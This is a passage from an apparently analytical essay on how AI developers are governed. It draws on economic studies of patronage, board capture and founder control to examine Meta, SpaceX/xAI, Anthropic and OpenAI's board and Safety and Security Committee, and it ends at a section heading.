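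Some admirals were much more biased than others. Voth and Xu compared 49 successive pairs of men at the top of the navy. Relatives promoted by the pairs who favoured family most heavily did worse as captains, while those promoted by the pairs who paid most attention to fighting records did better. On average, the navy gained more from the admirals' knowledge than it lost from their favouritism, but it had no guarantee that the next First Lord would choose well.

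### Why patronage helped in one case and hurt in the other

The two results mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The firmest colonial result is about how hard governors worked once appointed, and the naval result is about whom patrons picked. A patron could choose good people and still cause them to work less hard.

Whether a patron makes the officials he favors lazy depends on what they have to do to get the next job. Suppose an unconnected governor has a 20% chance of a better colony if he makes little effort and a 60% chance if he works hard, while a connected governor has a 70% chance either way. The connected governor has better prospects, but working hard doesn't improve them. In the navy, by contrast, a connected lieutenant gained more from each success than anyone else did, so his connection gave him an extra reason to fight. Once he became a post-captain,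 his rank no longer depended on his patron's goodwill.

Protection could still do harm in the navy. In 1757, the navy executed Admiral John Byng for failing to recapture Menorca from the French. Voth and Xu, in *Encouraging Others*, found that his relatives fought markedly better after his death. They found the same among relatives of other officers convicted by courts martial, and concluded that losing an influential connection was the main reason. This is a little hard to reconcile with their earlier paper, in which officers did slightly better while a relative was in power. Perhaps a connection helped an officer get good assignments but also made him less afraid of failure.

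The patrons also differed in what they knew. The Admiral of the Fleet had spent his life at sea and could judge a young officer's seamanship. The colonial minister was a politician, and what he knew about a governor from school or family may have had little to do with running a colony.

A captain's results were also much easier to see than a governor's. The Admiralty knew whether he had brought home an enemy ship, and it could check the log his lieutenants kept. A governor wrote his own reports, and the ministry depended on him for most of what it knew about his colony.

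Finally, the patrons had different things to lose. A bad captain in wartime could lose a battle, while a bad governor might cost his colony 4% of its revenue under a minister who would soon leave office. Voth and Xu's figures fit this explanation. Officers with connections to the Admiralty who were promoted in wartime went on to have about 1.9 more successes than other new captains, but connected officers promoted in peacetime had no advantage. The comparison is imperfect because captains promoted in peacetime had fewer chances to capture anything. Even so, Voth and Xu also found that fighting records counted for more in wartime promotions.

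In these respects, a developer's head of AI safety is more like a governor than a captain. Success in the job is largely the absence of accidents, and the company writes many of the reports that outsiders use to judge that success. The naval evidence therefore gives little support for letting a chief executive appoint a friend to the post. There is more support for letting him choose among engineers whose work he has watched for years, provided that someone else can see how well those he chooses perform.

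### Why a leader may want a weaker adviser

A patron may appoint a weak candidate because he likes him or because he is afraid of a stronger one. The second motive creates the *loyalty-competence trade-off*, in which a leader may prefer a weaker adviser who poses no threat over an abler one who might. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models this trade-off mathematically, using a ruler who has to choose a vizier, or chief minister.

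In their model, the danger comes from the vizier's good judgement. Suppose that someone plots against the ruler and asks the vizier to join. Half of all plots would succeed. A vizier who joins a successful plot gains 10, and one who joins a failed plot loses 20, because the ruler survives and punishes him. A mediocre vizier cannot tell a good plot from a bad one. If he joins, he can expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5,

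so he stays loyal. An able vizier can tell them apart. He joins only the plots that will succeed, and he gains 10 each time. The two men are equally greedy, and the able one is dangerous only because he is a better judge of plotters.

Harsher punishment does not solve the problem, because a ruler can punish a traitor only if he survives, and an able vizier betrays him only when the ruler won't survive. The ruler foresees this when he makes the appointment. A weak ruler who expects many plots is especially inclined to give up competence for safety.

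Zakharov (2016) finds a similar trade-off in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, using a model where the subordinate chooses how loyal to be. A mediocre subordinate has more reason to keep the present ruler in power than an able one, who can hope for a good job under the next ruler.

The same arithmetic works where nobody is plotting a coup. Suppose that an organisation faces a loss of 20. An able adviser would prevent it with probability 0.8 and a mediocre one with probability 0.5, so ability is worth

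(0.8 − 0.5) × 20 = 6.

The leader values his own post at 100. Hiring the able adviser might raise his chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, perhaps because the board would see her as an obvious successor. In that case he expects to lose 10 and gain 6, so he picks the mediocre adviser. He would break even if the added risk were 6 percentage points. An organisation that doesn't mind who leads it ignores the value he places on his post and always hires the able adviser.

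This example assumes that the leader bears the whole loss. If a bad release would do 200 worth of harm but only 20 of it would fall on him, ability is worth 60 to everyone together and still only 6 to him. He will then turn down the able adviser over the same small risk to his job, although the expected harm from doing so is ten times as large. In Goshen and Squire's terms, a conflict of interest has produced a competence cost.

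Sharing the power to appoint is one remedy, since a panel that doesn't fear for the leader's job has no reason to avoid able candidates. The model can also be used to argue for the opposite arrangement, because an able adviser is much less of a threat to a leader whom nobody can dismiss. If she raises his risk of losing the post by only 2 points, he loses 2 and gains 6 by hiring her, so he hires her. The worst appointments should come from leaders who control appointments but feel insecure, and this could include chief executives who influence the choice of directors.

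None of these numbers measures anything real. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists who developed the vizier model calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how something works but often impractical for precise estimates. Some of the best evidence on whether leaders outside palaces behave this way comes from Swedish town councils.

### Mediocre men in Swedish politics

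When a local party leader in Sweden draws up his list of candidates, he knows that able candidates may help the party win but may also replace him. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) examined how leaders dealt with this in 290 municipalities and seven parties, over ten elections between 1982 and 2014. They used tax-register data on the whole population and judged a politician competent if he or she earned more than otherwise similar people.

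If leaders fear able rivals, we would expect mediocre leaders to surround themselves with mediocre colleagues. Besley and colleagues found that more competent leaders tended to have more competent fellow politicians. This fits the prediction but could have other causes. For example, able leaders may attract able people, or some towns may have few able people to choose from.

A 1993 reform provided a better test. The Social Democratic Party required its local branches to alternate men and women on their lists, and some branches had to change their lists much more than others. Besley and colleagues found that the male politicians became more competent, with the largest gains where the quota increased the number of women most. They think a key reason was that mediocre male leaders resigned. These findings contradict the common criticism that gender quotas push out qualified men in favour of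 less qualified women.

The rise in male competence does not prove on its own that leaders had been afraid of able men, since a party with fewer places for men may just drop the weakest ones. The leaders' resignations fit the fear explanation better, because a mediocre leader who had survived by filling the list with weak allies would be in trouble once he had to give up half the places. The party's national rule limited how local leaders could choose candidates without choosing any itself, and that seems to have improved the choices.

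### Are elected leaders better educated?

In an earlier version of the vizier paper, Egorov and Sonin claim that democracies generally have more talented people in government, and they trace this partly to the problems dictators have with their viziers. The claim is hard to check because nobody has a measure of talent that works for both a Victorian prime minister and a modern general.

Besley and another economist, Marta Reynal-Querol, used education instead. In *Do Democracies Select More Educated Leaders?* (2011), they compared more than 1,400 national leaders who held power between 1848 and 2004. Democracies were about 20% more likely to choose highly educated leaders, even after the economists adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time. The study compares only the leaders themselves, so it doesn't test whether dictators choose weak advisers. It does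 suggest that wider competition for the top job doesn't have to produce less qualified leaders.

Education is a poor measure of competence, though. For much of that period, getting a degree depended heavily on having rich parents. A degree also shows what someone could do at 22, which may be a weak guide to how he will handle a crisis at 60. Nelson, who went to sea as a boy, would have scored badly by that measure. In *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu studied national leaders, members of the United States Congress and Brazilian mayors. They found that politicians with degrees generally performed no better than those without, and were no less likely to be corrupt.

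## Companies controlled by one person: Meta and SpaceX

In the vizier example, a leader nobody could dismiss had little reason to avoid able advisers. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are close to that position because they hold shares that carry extra votes. Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now called Meta, in 2004 and has run it since. Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX, which took over his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026.

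### How 13.5% of the shares carry 60.8% of the votes

A *dual-class* company issues two kinds of shares with different voting rights. At Meta, a Class A share, the kind that trades on the stock exchange, carries one vote, and a Class B share carries ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, lists 2,196.0 million Class A shares and 342.4 million Class B shares. Zuckerberg controls 0.6 million Class A shares and 341.8 million Class B shares. His share of the stock is

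(0.6 + 341.8) ÷ (2,196.0 + 342.4) = 13.5%,

and his share of the votes is

(0.6 + 10 × 341.8) ÷ (2,196.0 + 10 × 342.4) = 60.8%.

A founder who held all the ten-vote shares could control the company with an even smaller stake. If he owned one of every eleven shares, that share's ten votes would equal the combined votes of the other ten, so any stake above 9.1% would give him a majority.

In May 2026, a pension plan that owns Meta shares proposed giving each share one vote. The proposal lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, as the board recommended, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. If he also followed the board in the election of directors, the other shareholders withheld 55% of their votes from one director, John Elkann, who still won his seat.

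However, one vote per share would not necessarily make Meta more careful with AI. At the same meeting, about two-thirds of the votes other than Zuckerberg's went against a proposal for Meta to report on the risks of the data it uses to train AI. Almost four-fifths went against a proposal to assess how its chatbots affect data protection. The other shareholders also rejected, by about eight to one, a proposal for a report on linking executives' pay to child safety. Three months later, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. These investors sided with the board even though they had money at stake. People whom Meta's models might harm have no vote under either rule unless they own shares.

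### Who can dismiss whom

Meta's directors have very little real control over Zuckerberg. They can formally dismiss him, because Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, but every director stands for election each year, and Zuckerberg holds enough votes to decide the result.

Zuckerberg has less formal power over nominations. Only a committee of independent directors may recommend candidates, and the board cannot nominate anyone without the committee's approval. The Nasdaq stock exchange doesn't require this of a *controlled company*, in which one holder has most of the votes, and it also lets such a company have a board on which most directors are not independent. Meta has chosen not to use these exemptions, and eleven of its twelve directors are independent by Nasdaq's definition.

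That definition leaves a lot to the board's judgement. Meta's board counted Hock Tan as independent although Meta paid Broadcom, the chip company he runs, about $2.3 billion in 2025. He left the board in May 2026. Peggy Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, was once finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Zuckerberg and his wife. Neither fact shows that the director judged anything badly, but directors can have business or career ties to the person they supervise and still count as independent.

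Even if Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, outsiders could not take over Meta's board immediately. When Class B shares no longer carry most of the votes, directors will automatically switch to staggered three-year terms, so a new majority would need two annual meetings to replace most of them.

Musk has stronger protection. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, he held 12.3% of its Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which also carry ten votes each. Together they gave him 85.1% of the votes, as investingLive (2026) reported from the company's filing. New shares dilute that percentage, but his control of the board does not depend on it. Under the rules in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the directors, and all shareholders elect the rest. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII,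 2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected to this arrangement, pointing out that Class B holders could elect and remove 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share existed.

Only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Investors complained about this in a letter, noting that he can lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told the journalists Wang and Binnie that such a rule is uncommon. Boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

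In an emergency, Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg and cancel a dangerous release the same day, perhaps before he had time to replace them, whereas SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk. SpaceX also intends to use the exemptions for controlled companies, so it would not need a majority of independent directors. At Anthropic, another AI developer, seven founders would have joint control through a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters.

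### AI safety on the board's agenda

None of the three standing committees on Meta's board deals only with AI safety. The audit and privacy committee oversees generative AI along with the company's accounts, taxes, cybersecurity, privacy programme and policies on young people's well-being. The risk and strategy committee, which Meta set up in June 2025, met twice that year. Its members are two technology investors, a former energy trader and the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts organisation.

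In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. They wrote before xAI became part of SpaceX, but their proposal could also apply to larger companies. Such a committee might reduce competence costs, because a few directors would be specifically responsible for understanding the test results. It would do less to reduce conflict costs at Meta or SpaceX, because its members would owe their seats to the man whose releases they were reviewing.

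### What happens when the boss helps choose the board

Economists have studied that problem in ordinary companies. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack looked at more than 300 large American companies in the 1990s. They counted a chief executive as involved in choosing directors if he sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as people who did business with the company.

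Shivdasani and Yermack also measured how share prices moved when companies announced new independent directors. Investors reacted less favourably if the chief executive had helped choose them. This shows what investors expected of the directors, but not how the directors later behaved. Both results are correlations, because companies that involve the chief executive in choosing directors may differ from others in ways that also affect the board. Meta would do well on this measure because Zuckerberg doesn't sit on the nominating committee, but the measure doesn't account for his power to vote the committee's members off the board.

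Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen used a different test in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). They called a director *co-opted* if the director joined the board after the chief executive took office. In data on large American companies from 1996 to 2010, they found that boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. These boards also paid the chief executive more, without tying pay more closely to performance. Independent directors seemed to supervise effectively only if they had joined before the chief executive took office.

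Coles and colleagues adjusted for how long the chief executive had served, but this evidence is still mostly correlational. An able chief executive may keep his job longer and persuade the board to accept directors he likes. All eleven of Meta's other directors joined after Zuckerberg took charge. Most founder-led companies would have a similar proportion of such directors, so this does little to distinguish Meta from them, but it puts them all at the end of the scale where Coles and colleagues found the weakest supervision.

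### How successful executives get weaker boards

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, 1998) uses a model to explain why sensible directors may agree to become weaker supervisors. In the model, the chief executive and the existing directors bargain over his pay and who joins the board.

Suppose the directors expect profits of 100 under the present chief executive and 80 under the best available replacement. The company would lose 20 if he left, so he can demand something for staying. Close supervision is worth 5 to the company, and he would give up 8 in pay to avoid it. Both sides are therefore better off if the company appoints a friendlier director instead of giving him a pay rise of 6. If a replacement would also bring in profits of 100, he has nothing to bargain with, and the directors keep watching him closely.

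The model predicts that boards become less independent as a chief executive builds up a record of success. This makes the correlations hard to interpret, because if successful executives get weak boards, companies with weak boards may perform well even though the weakness does some harm.

Neither side in this bargain considers what supervision is worth to the public. A founder with most of the votes doesn't have to bargain, because he starts out with the kind of board that other executives must earn.

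### Why an executive tells a friendly board more

One disadvantage of a strict board is that the chief executive may tell it less, as Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). Directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. They need information for both jobs, and he controls much of it. If he tells them about a problem, he gets better advice but also gives them a reason to overrule him.

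Suppose he learns that a new model may help burglars. The directors' advice would be worth 10 to him, but he would lose 30 if they cancelled the release. A friendly board would cancel it with probability 0.2, so by telling them he can expect to gain

10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4.

A strict board would cancel it with probability 0.5. Telling that board would leave him worse off, since

10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5,

so he keeps quiet. The strict board then gives no advice and cancels nothing, because it doesn't know there is a problem. The friendly board at least gives advice and has a 20% chance of stopping the release. The same board can therefore be a good adviser and a poor monitor, and its reluctance to intervene is the cause of both.

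Some of Meta's directors seem well placed to advise. Patrick Collison and Charles Songhurst belonged to the Meta Advisory Group before joining the board, and Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and became the company's president. People who move between these roles probably hear a lot about the company, but they may be reluctant to overrule people they have worked with.

Adams and Ferreira's argument is a theoretical model, so it cannot show how often executives hide information from strict boards. They also assume that the chief executive decides what the directors learn. If the safety team had to send its test results straight to the board, he could not withhold them, and the board would lose less by being strict. Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the jobs of advising and overseeing the executive between separate boards, which would let him seek advice from people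 who cannot overrule him.

### Founder control as a company ages

Meta's board defends the dual-class structure because it says the structure lets managers focus on the long term. Some evidence suggests that investors value founder control when a company is young. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar companies with one class of shares. The dual-class companies tended to be worth more when they first sold shares to the public, but that advantage disappeared after about six to nine years and then became a disadvantage.

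This comparison also shows only a correlation, since founders choose whether to have two classes of shares, and those who keep them for decades may differ from those who give them up. Even so, the pattern supports giving extra votes an expiry date, and Meta's shareholders voted in May on a proposal to phase them out within seven years. Meta has been publicly traded since 2012, well past the age at which the advantage usually disappears. SpaceX went public only in 2026, but Musk founded it in 2002, so it isn't obvious which date to count from. The study measured value to investors, not safety.

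### More extreme results

One person's decisions are likely to vary more than a group's. If five directors each make an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of their average is about 4.5 (10 ÷ √5). A chief executive who can ignore the directors acts on his own estimate, which may be unusually good or bad.

Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira looked for this effect in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005). They studied 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999, and treated a chief executive as more powerful if he was a founder, was the only executive on the board, or held the other top titles. They predicted each company's performance from its other characteristics, then tested whether actual results were further from the prediction, in either direction, when the chief executive was powerful.

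Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, which were among both the best and the worst performers. The researchers adjusted for differences between companies, but power was not randomly assigned. For example, founders may prefer risky businesses, which would make their results vary more even if boards made all the decisions.

The total return on Meta's shares, which counts dividends as well as price changes, was −64% in 2022 and +194% in 2023, compared with −30% and +64% for the group of companies Meta uses as a benchmark. These figures illustrate the idea but don't test it, because a single company nearly always varies more than a group average.

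### When any company can release and none can stop the others

An investor can tolerate this variation by buying shares in many companies, because gains on some offset losses on others. The public may not be able to offset the harm from dangerous AI models in the same way.

Suppose that five companies develop the same dangerous model. If boards are in charge, each company tests it for five, six or seven months before release, with equal probability. If founders are in charge, each tests it for zero, six or twelve months. The average is six months in both cases. But if one release is enough to put the model in criminals' hands, the public's safety depends on the shortest test. Among the five board-run companies, the shortest test lasts 5.1 months on average, while among the founder-run companies it lasts only 0.8 months. The chance that at least one founder does no testing is

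1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can take an action alone, the action is more likely to happen than the typical member's judgement would suggest, because only one person has to misjudge the risk.

Even if boards were all too lax, a bold founder would be unlikely to keep the public safe, though a defender of founder control might call him the only hope. Suppose the model needs eight months of testing, the boards all release it too early, and each founder has a one-in-three chance of testing for long enough. All five founders must do so to keep the public safe, and the chance of that is 0.4%. The bold founder would help much more if he could stop everyone else from releasing the model. The longest test would then decide the release date, and it would last 11.2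 months on average with founders and 6.9 with boards.

The case against variation in testing depends on how the harm happens. If each model could harm only its own company's customers, and every extra month of testing prevented the same amount of harm, the two groups would do equally well. The argument is strongest for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back. The argument's weakest point is the assumption that founders vary more in how carefully they test, since Adams, Almeida and Ferreira measured share returns, not safety.

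### The Muse delay

A controlling founder can also order his own company to slow down. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic called on the AI industry to slow development. Zuckerberg replied in a post that Meta had already delayed Muse's launch by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it a personal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user.

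A delay of several months costs money, and impatient investors might punish an ordinary chief executive for it. They cannot dismiss Zuckerberg, so he can wait without risking his job. This is an advantage of concentrated control, and the Muse delay is a plausible example.

But this is weak evidence that founders are more careful. The account comes from Zuckerberg himself, in a post arguing that each developer can be trusted to set its own pace, and he did not say what problem Meta had found or how it fixed it. Companies without a single controlling founder also hold products back. For example, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model especially good at cybersecurity.

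The delay also affected only Meta, and Zuckerberg stressed that he had not first asked other companies to do the same. In the example of the five companies, a founder who extends testing from six months to twelve doesn't help the public if another founder has already released a similar model untested. His caution matters most when his company is ahead, because no other company then has a similar model to release.

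Zuckerberg argued that every developer has good reasons to be careful, because people won't want agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm. The first reason doesn't cover misuse, since a burglar would also want an agent that obeyed him. Liability covers harm to other people, but only if they can prove who caused it and the company can afford to pay. If those incentives had failed and Zuckerberg had wanted to launch Muse on time, the only people at Meta with the formal power to overrule him would have been directors he could vote out at the next annual meeting.

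## OpenAI's board, from the 2023 dismissal to the 2026 appointments

OpenAI's directors once had the power over their chief executive that Meta's directors lack. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit kept control and capped the profits that investors and employees could make. The nonprofit had a *self-perpetuating board*, whose members choose their own successors. Several directors were *mission guardians*, who have no financial stake in a company and may put its public purpose above its investors' wishes.

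Much of the evidence about this board comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Several people involved in the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 testified about it under oath. In May 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court did not decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

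### Four votes out of six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three had left by the summer. The investor Reid Hoffman left to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments, and the former congressman Will Hurd left to run for president. Shivon Zilis left as Elon Musk was starting his own AI company. Dworetzky and Harris (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, describe her as the mother of Musk's children and her relationship with him as close and complicated.

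The six remaining directors did not fill the three empty seats. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Helen Toner, who studied AI policy, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. They would have needed a fifth vote on the full board of nine, so the three departures allowed four directors to remove the chief executive without any change to the rules.

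### The five days

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. Testimony suggests that the directors had gradually lost trust in him, though the board gave few details at the time and many people guessed that it feared a new and dangerous model. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. McCauley spoke of resistance to oversight, lies and worries among senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

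Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief at the time, described similar behaviour. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Musk's side had an interest in making Altman look bad, and Sutskever and Murati had both since started their own AI companies. Even so, their accounts agree with McCauley's that the board could overrule Altman but depended on him and his managers for the information it needed to know when to do so.

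Musk's lawyers also claimed that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this was true. He said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because his answer assumed the claim was true, it was not evidence for the claim.

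Weiss recounts that after the dismissal Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back, and some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Altman himself was not sure he would return. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange in which he asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

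The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

It is harder to establish who chose the new directors. Under the rules, only the board could appoint them. Musk's original complaint alleged that Altman had "hand-picked" them and Microsoft had "blessed" them. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes someone else's description of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as instrumental in choosing the new board. D'Angelo stayed on from the old board, which suggests that it had some say too. If the allegations are even partly right, Altman and Microsoft, the company's biggest backer, helped choose the directors who were supposed to supervise him, though neither had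 any formal right to do so.

The directors had formal control throughout, but the people who could leave and take the company's value with them had the real control. That does not prove the directors were right. Many employees had money at stake, but they had also worked with Altman and may sincerely have thought the board was making a mistake. The board had explained so little that employees had few facts that might have changed their minds.

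### Why a sincere director may give way

Weiss illustrates this kind of pressure with a hypothetical start-up controlled by a director who cares only about the public. A safety feature would make the start-up's first product worth 10 more to society but slightly less profitable. The company has almost run out of money, and its funder threatens to withdraw unless the product goes on sale at once, without the feature. If the director refuses, the company closes and society gets 0.

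Suppose first that the product is worth −15 to society without the feature and −5 with it. It does harm either way, so the director would never release it. The threat therefore changes nothing, so the social loss from it is 0.

If the product is worth −5 to society without the feature and 5 with it, a director who was not under threat would add the feature, and society would gain 5. Under the threat, she has to choose between releasing a harmful product and closing the company. She lets the company close, and society misses out on the gain of 5.

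Finally, suppose that the product is worth 5 without the feature and 15 with it. Closing the company would bring 0, so the director gives way and releases the product without the feature. Society gets 5 instead of 15, a loss of 10. The largest loss therefore occurs where the director gives in, even though that was her best choice. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist", who puts minimising risk above everything else, would be immune to such pressure. That director would also do harm by rejecting useful products.

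This argument assumes the funder would carry out its threat. Suppose the funder would earn 12 from the product without the feature, 9 with it, and nothing if the company closed. If it knew the director would never give way, it would do better to accept the feature and earn 9. The threat is worth making only because she might compromise. A sincere director could therefore do better with a rule that binds her, such as one that forbids any release without a safety committee's approval, provided the funder believes she cannot get around it.

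OpenAI's directors were in a worse position than the director in this example, because closing the company might not have stopped the work. Altman had an offer from Microsoft, and most of the staff were threatening to follow him. If they had released the same product there without the safety feature, the directors' refusal to give way would have brought society the value of the unsafe product instead of 0. The last column of the table extends Weiss's example to this case.

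| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Social loss if the product dies with the company | Social loss if the staff release it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | 0 | 15 |
| −5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, the director can't protect the public from even the most harmful product, so she may give way and hope for some influence over the next one.

Microsoft still has some of what it would need to continue without OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that under an October 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AI has reached human-level general ability, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which makes it easier for OpenAI to get computing power elsewhere. But OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services,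 so the two companies will remain closely tied.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

In 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After both officials intervened, OpenAI changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to object to the new version. Nobody at OpenAI had appointed them or could dismiss them, which probably gave their objections more weight than similar ones from employees.

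The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation received only 26% of the company's equity, but its special shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) describes these powers. The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of its main assets, and nearly any new shares that carry votes for directors.

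The Foundation can also remove the company's directors, but this right is non-exclusive, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring. Others may therefore be able to remove a director, though only the Foundation can choose a replacement.

On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. This rule is unusually strict, but it still leaves a financial motive, because a director could sincerely argue that the OpenAI Foundation's money also serves the mission. By September 2026, the Foundation's stake in the company was worth nearly $200 billion, so if delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion. That is twice the minimum it planned to invest in 2026 in medical research, AI safety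 and other causes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

A bigger weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. In early September 2026, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board. So when the Foundation reviews a decision by the company's directors, most of the reviewers are reviewing their own decision. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each. The company's compliance chief teaches it with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps train the people who supervise the company.

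The attorneys general remain involved, but the agreements do not let either of them appoint a director. California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up control of the company or change its mission, and can take disputes to court. In terms of the five powers, the attorneys general have some access to evidence and can challenge certain changes, but the Foundation's directors still choose their fellow directors.

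### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's strongest power over AI models lies with its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. Its chairman, Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors.

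The committee is therefore a second reviewer that must approve a release, but it adds little if it relies on the same information as the company's board or has the same goals. When OpenAI gave the committee its present authority in September 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. All three also sat on the company's board in 2026. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making important changes to the committee's authority, but the California agreement doesn't require similar notice for changes to its membership. A board that wanted a more lenient committee could therefore replace its members instead of reducing its powers.

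Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and adds that he reported no resistance from the company. His testimony weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

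Still, Kolter did not explain what was wrong with the delayed models or how long the delays lasted. A company that accepts a two-week delay may still fight a two-year one, so his testimony does not show that the committee would win a serious dispute. He also testified in May 2026, before OpenAI paused training and shelved a planned release later that year.

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has its own staff to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to manage its grants. Without such staff, the members must rely heavily on tests and summaries from the company they are checking. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may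 not have meant to play down the committee. But a committee that can reject a model needs somebody who can check the company's work, even if the committee does no research.

### The appointment of Paul Christiano

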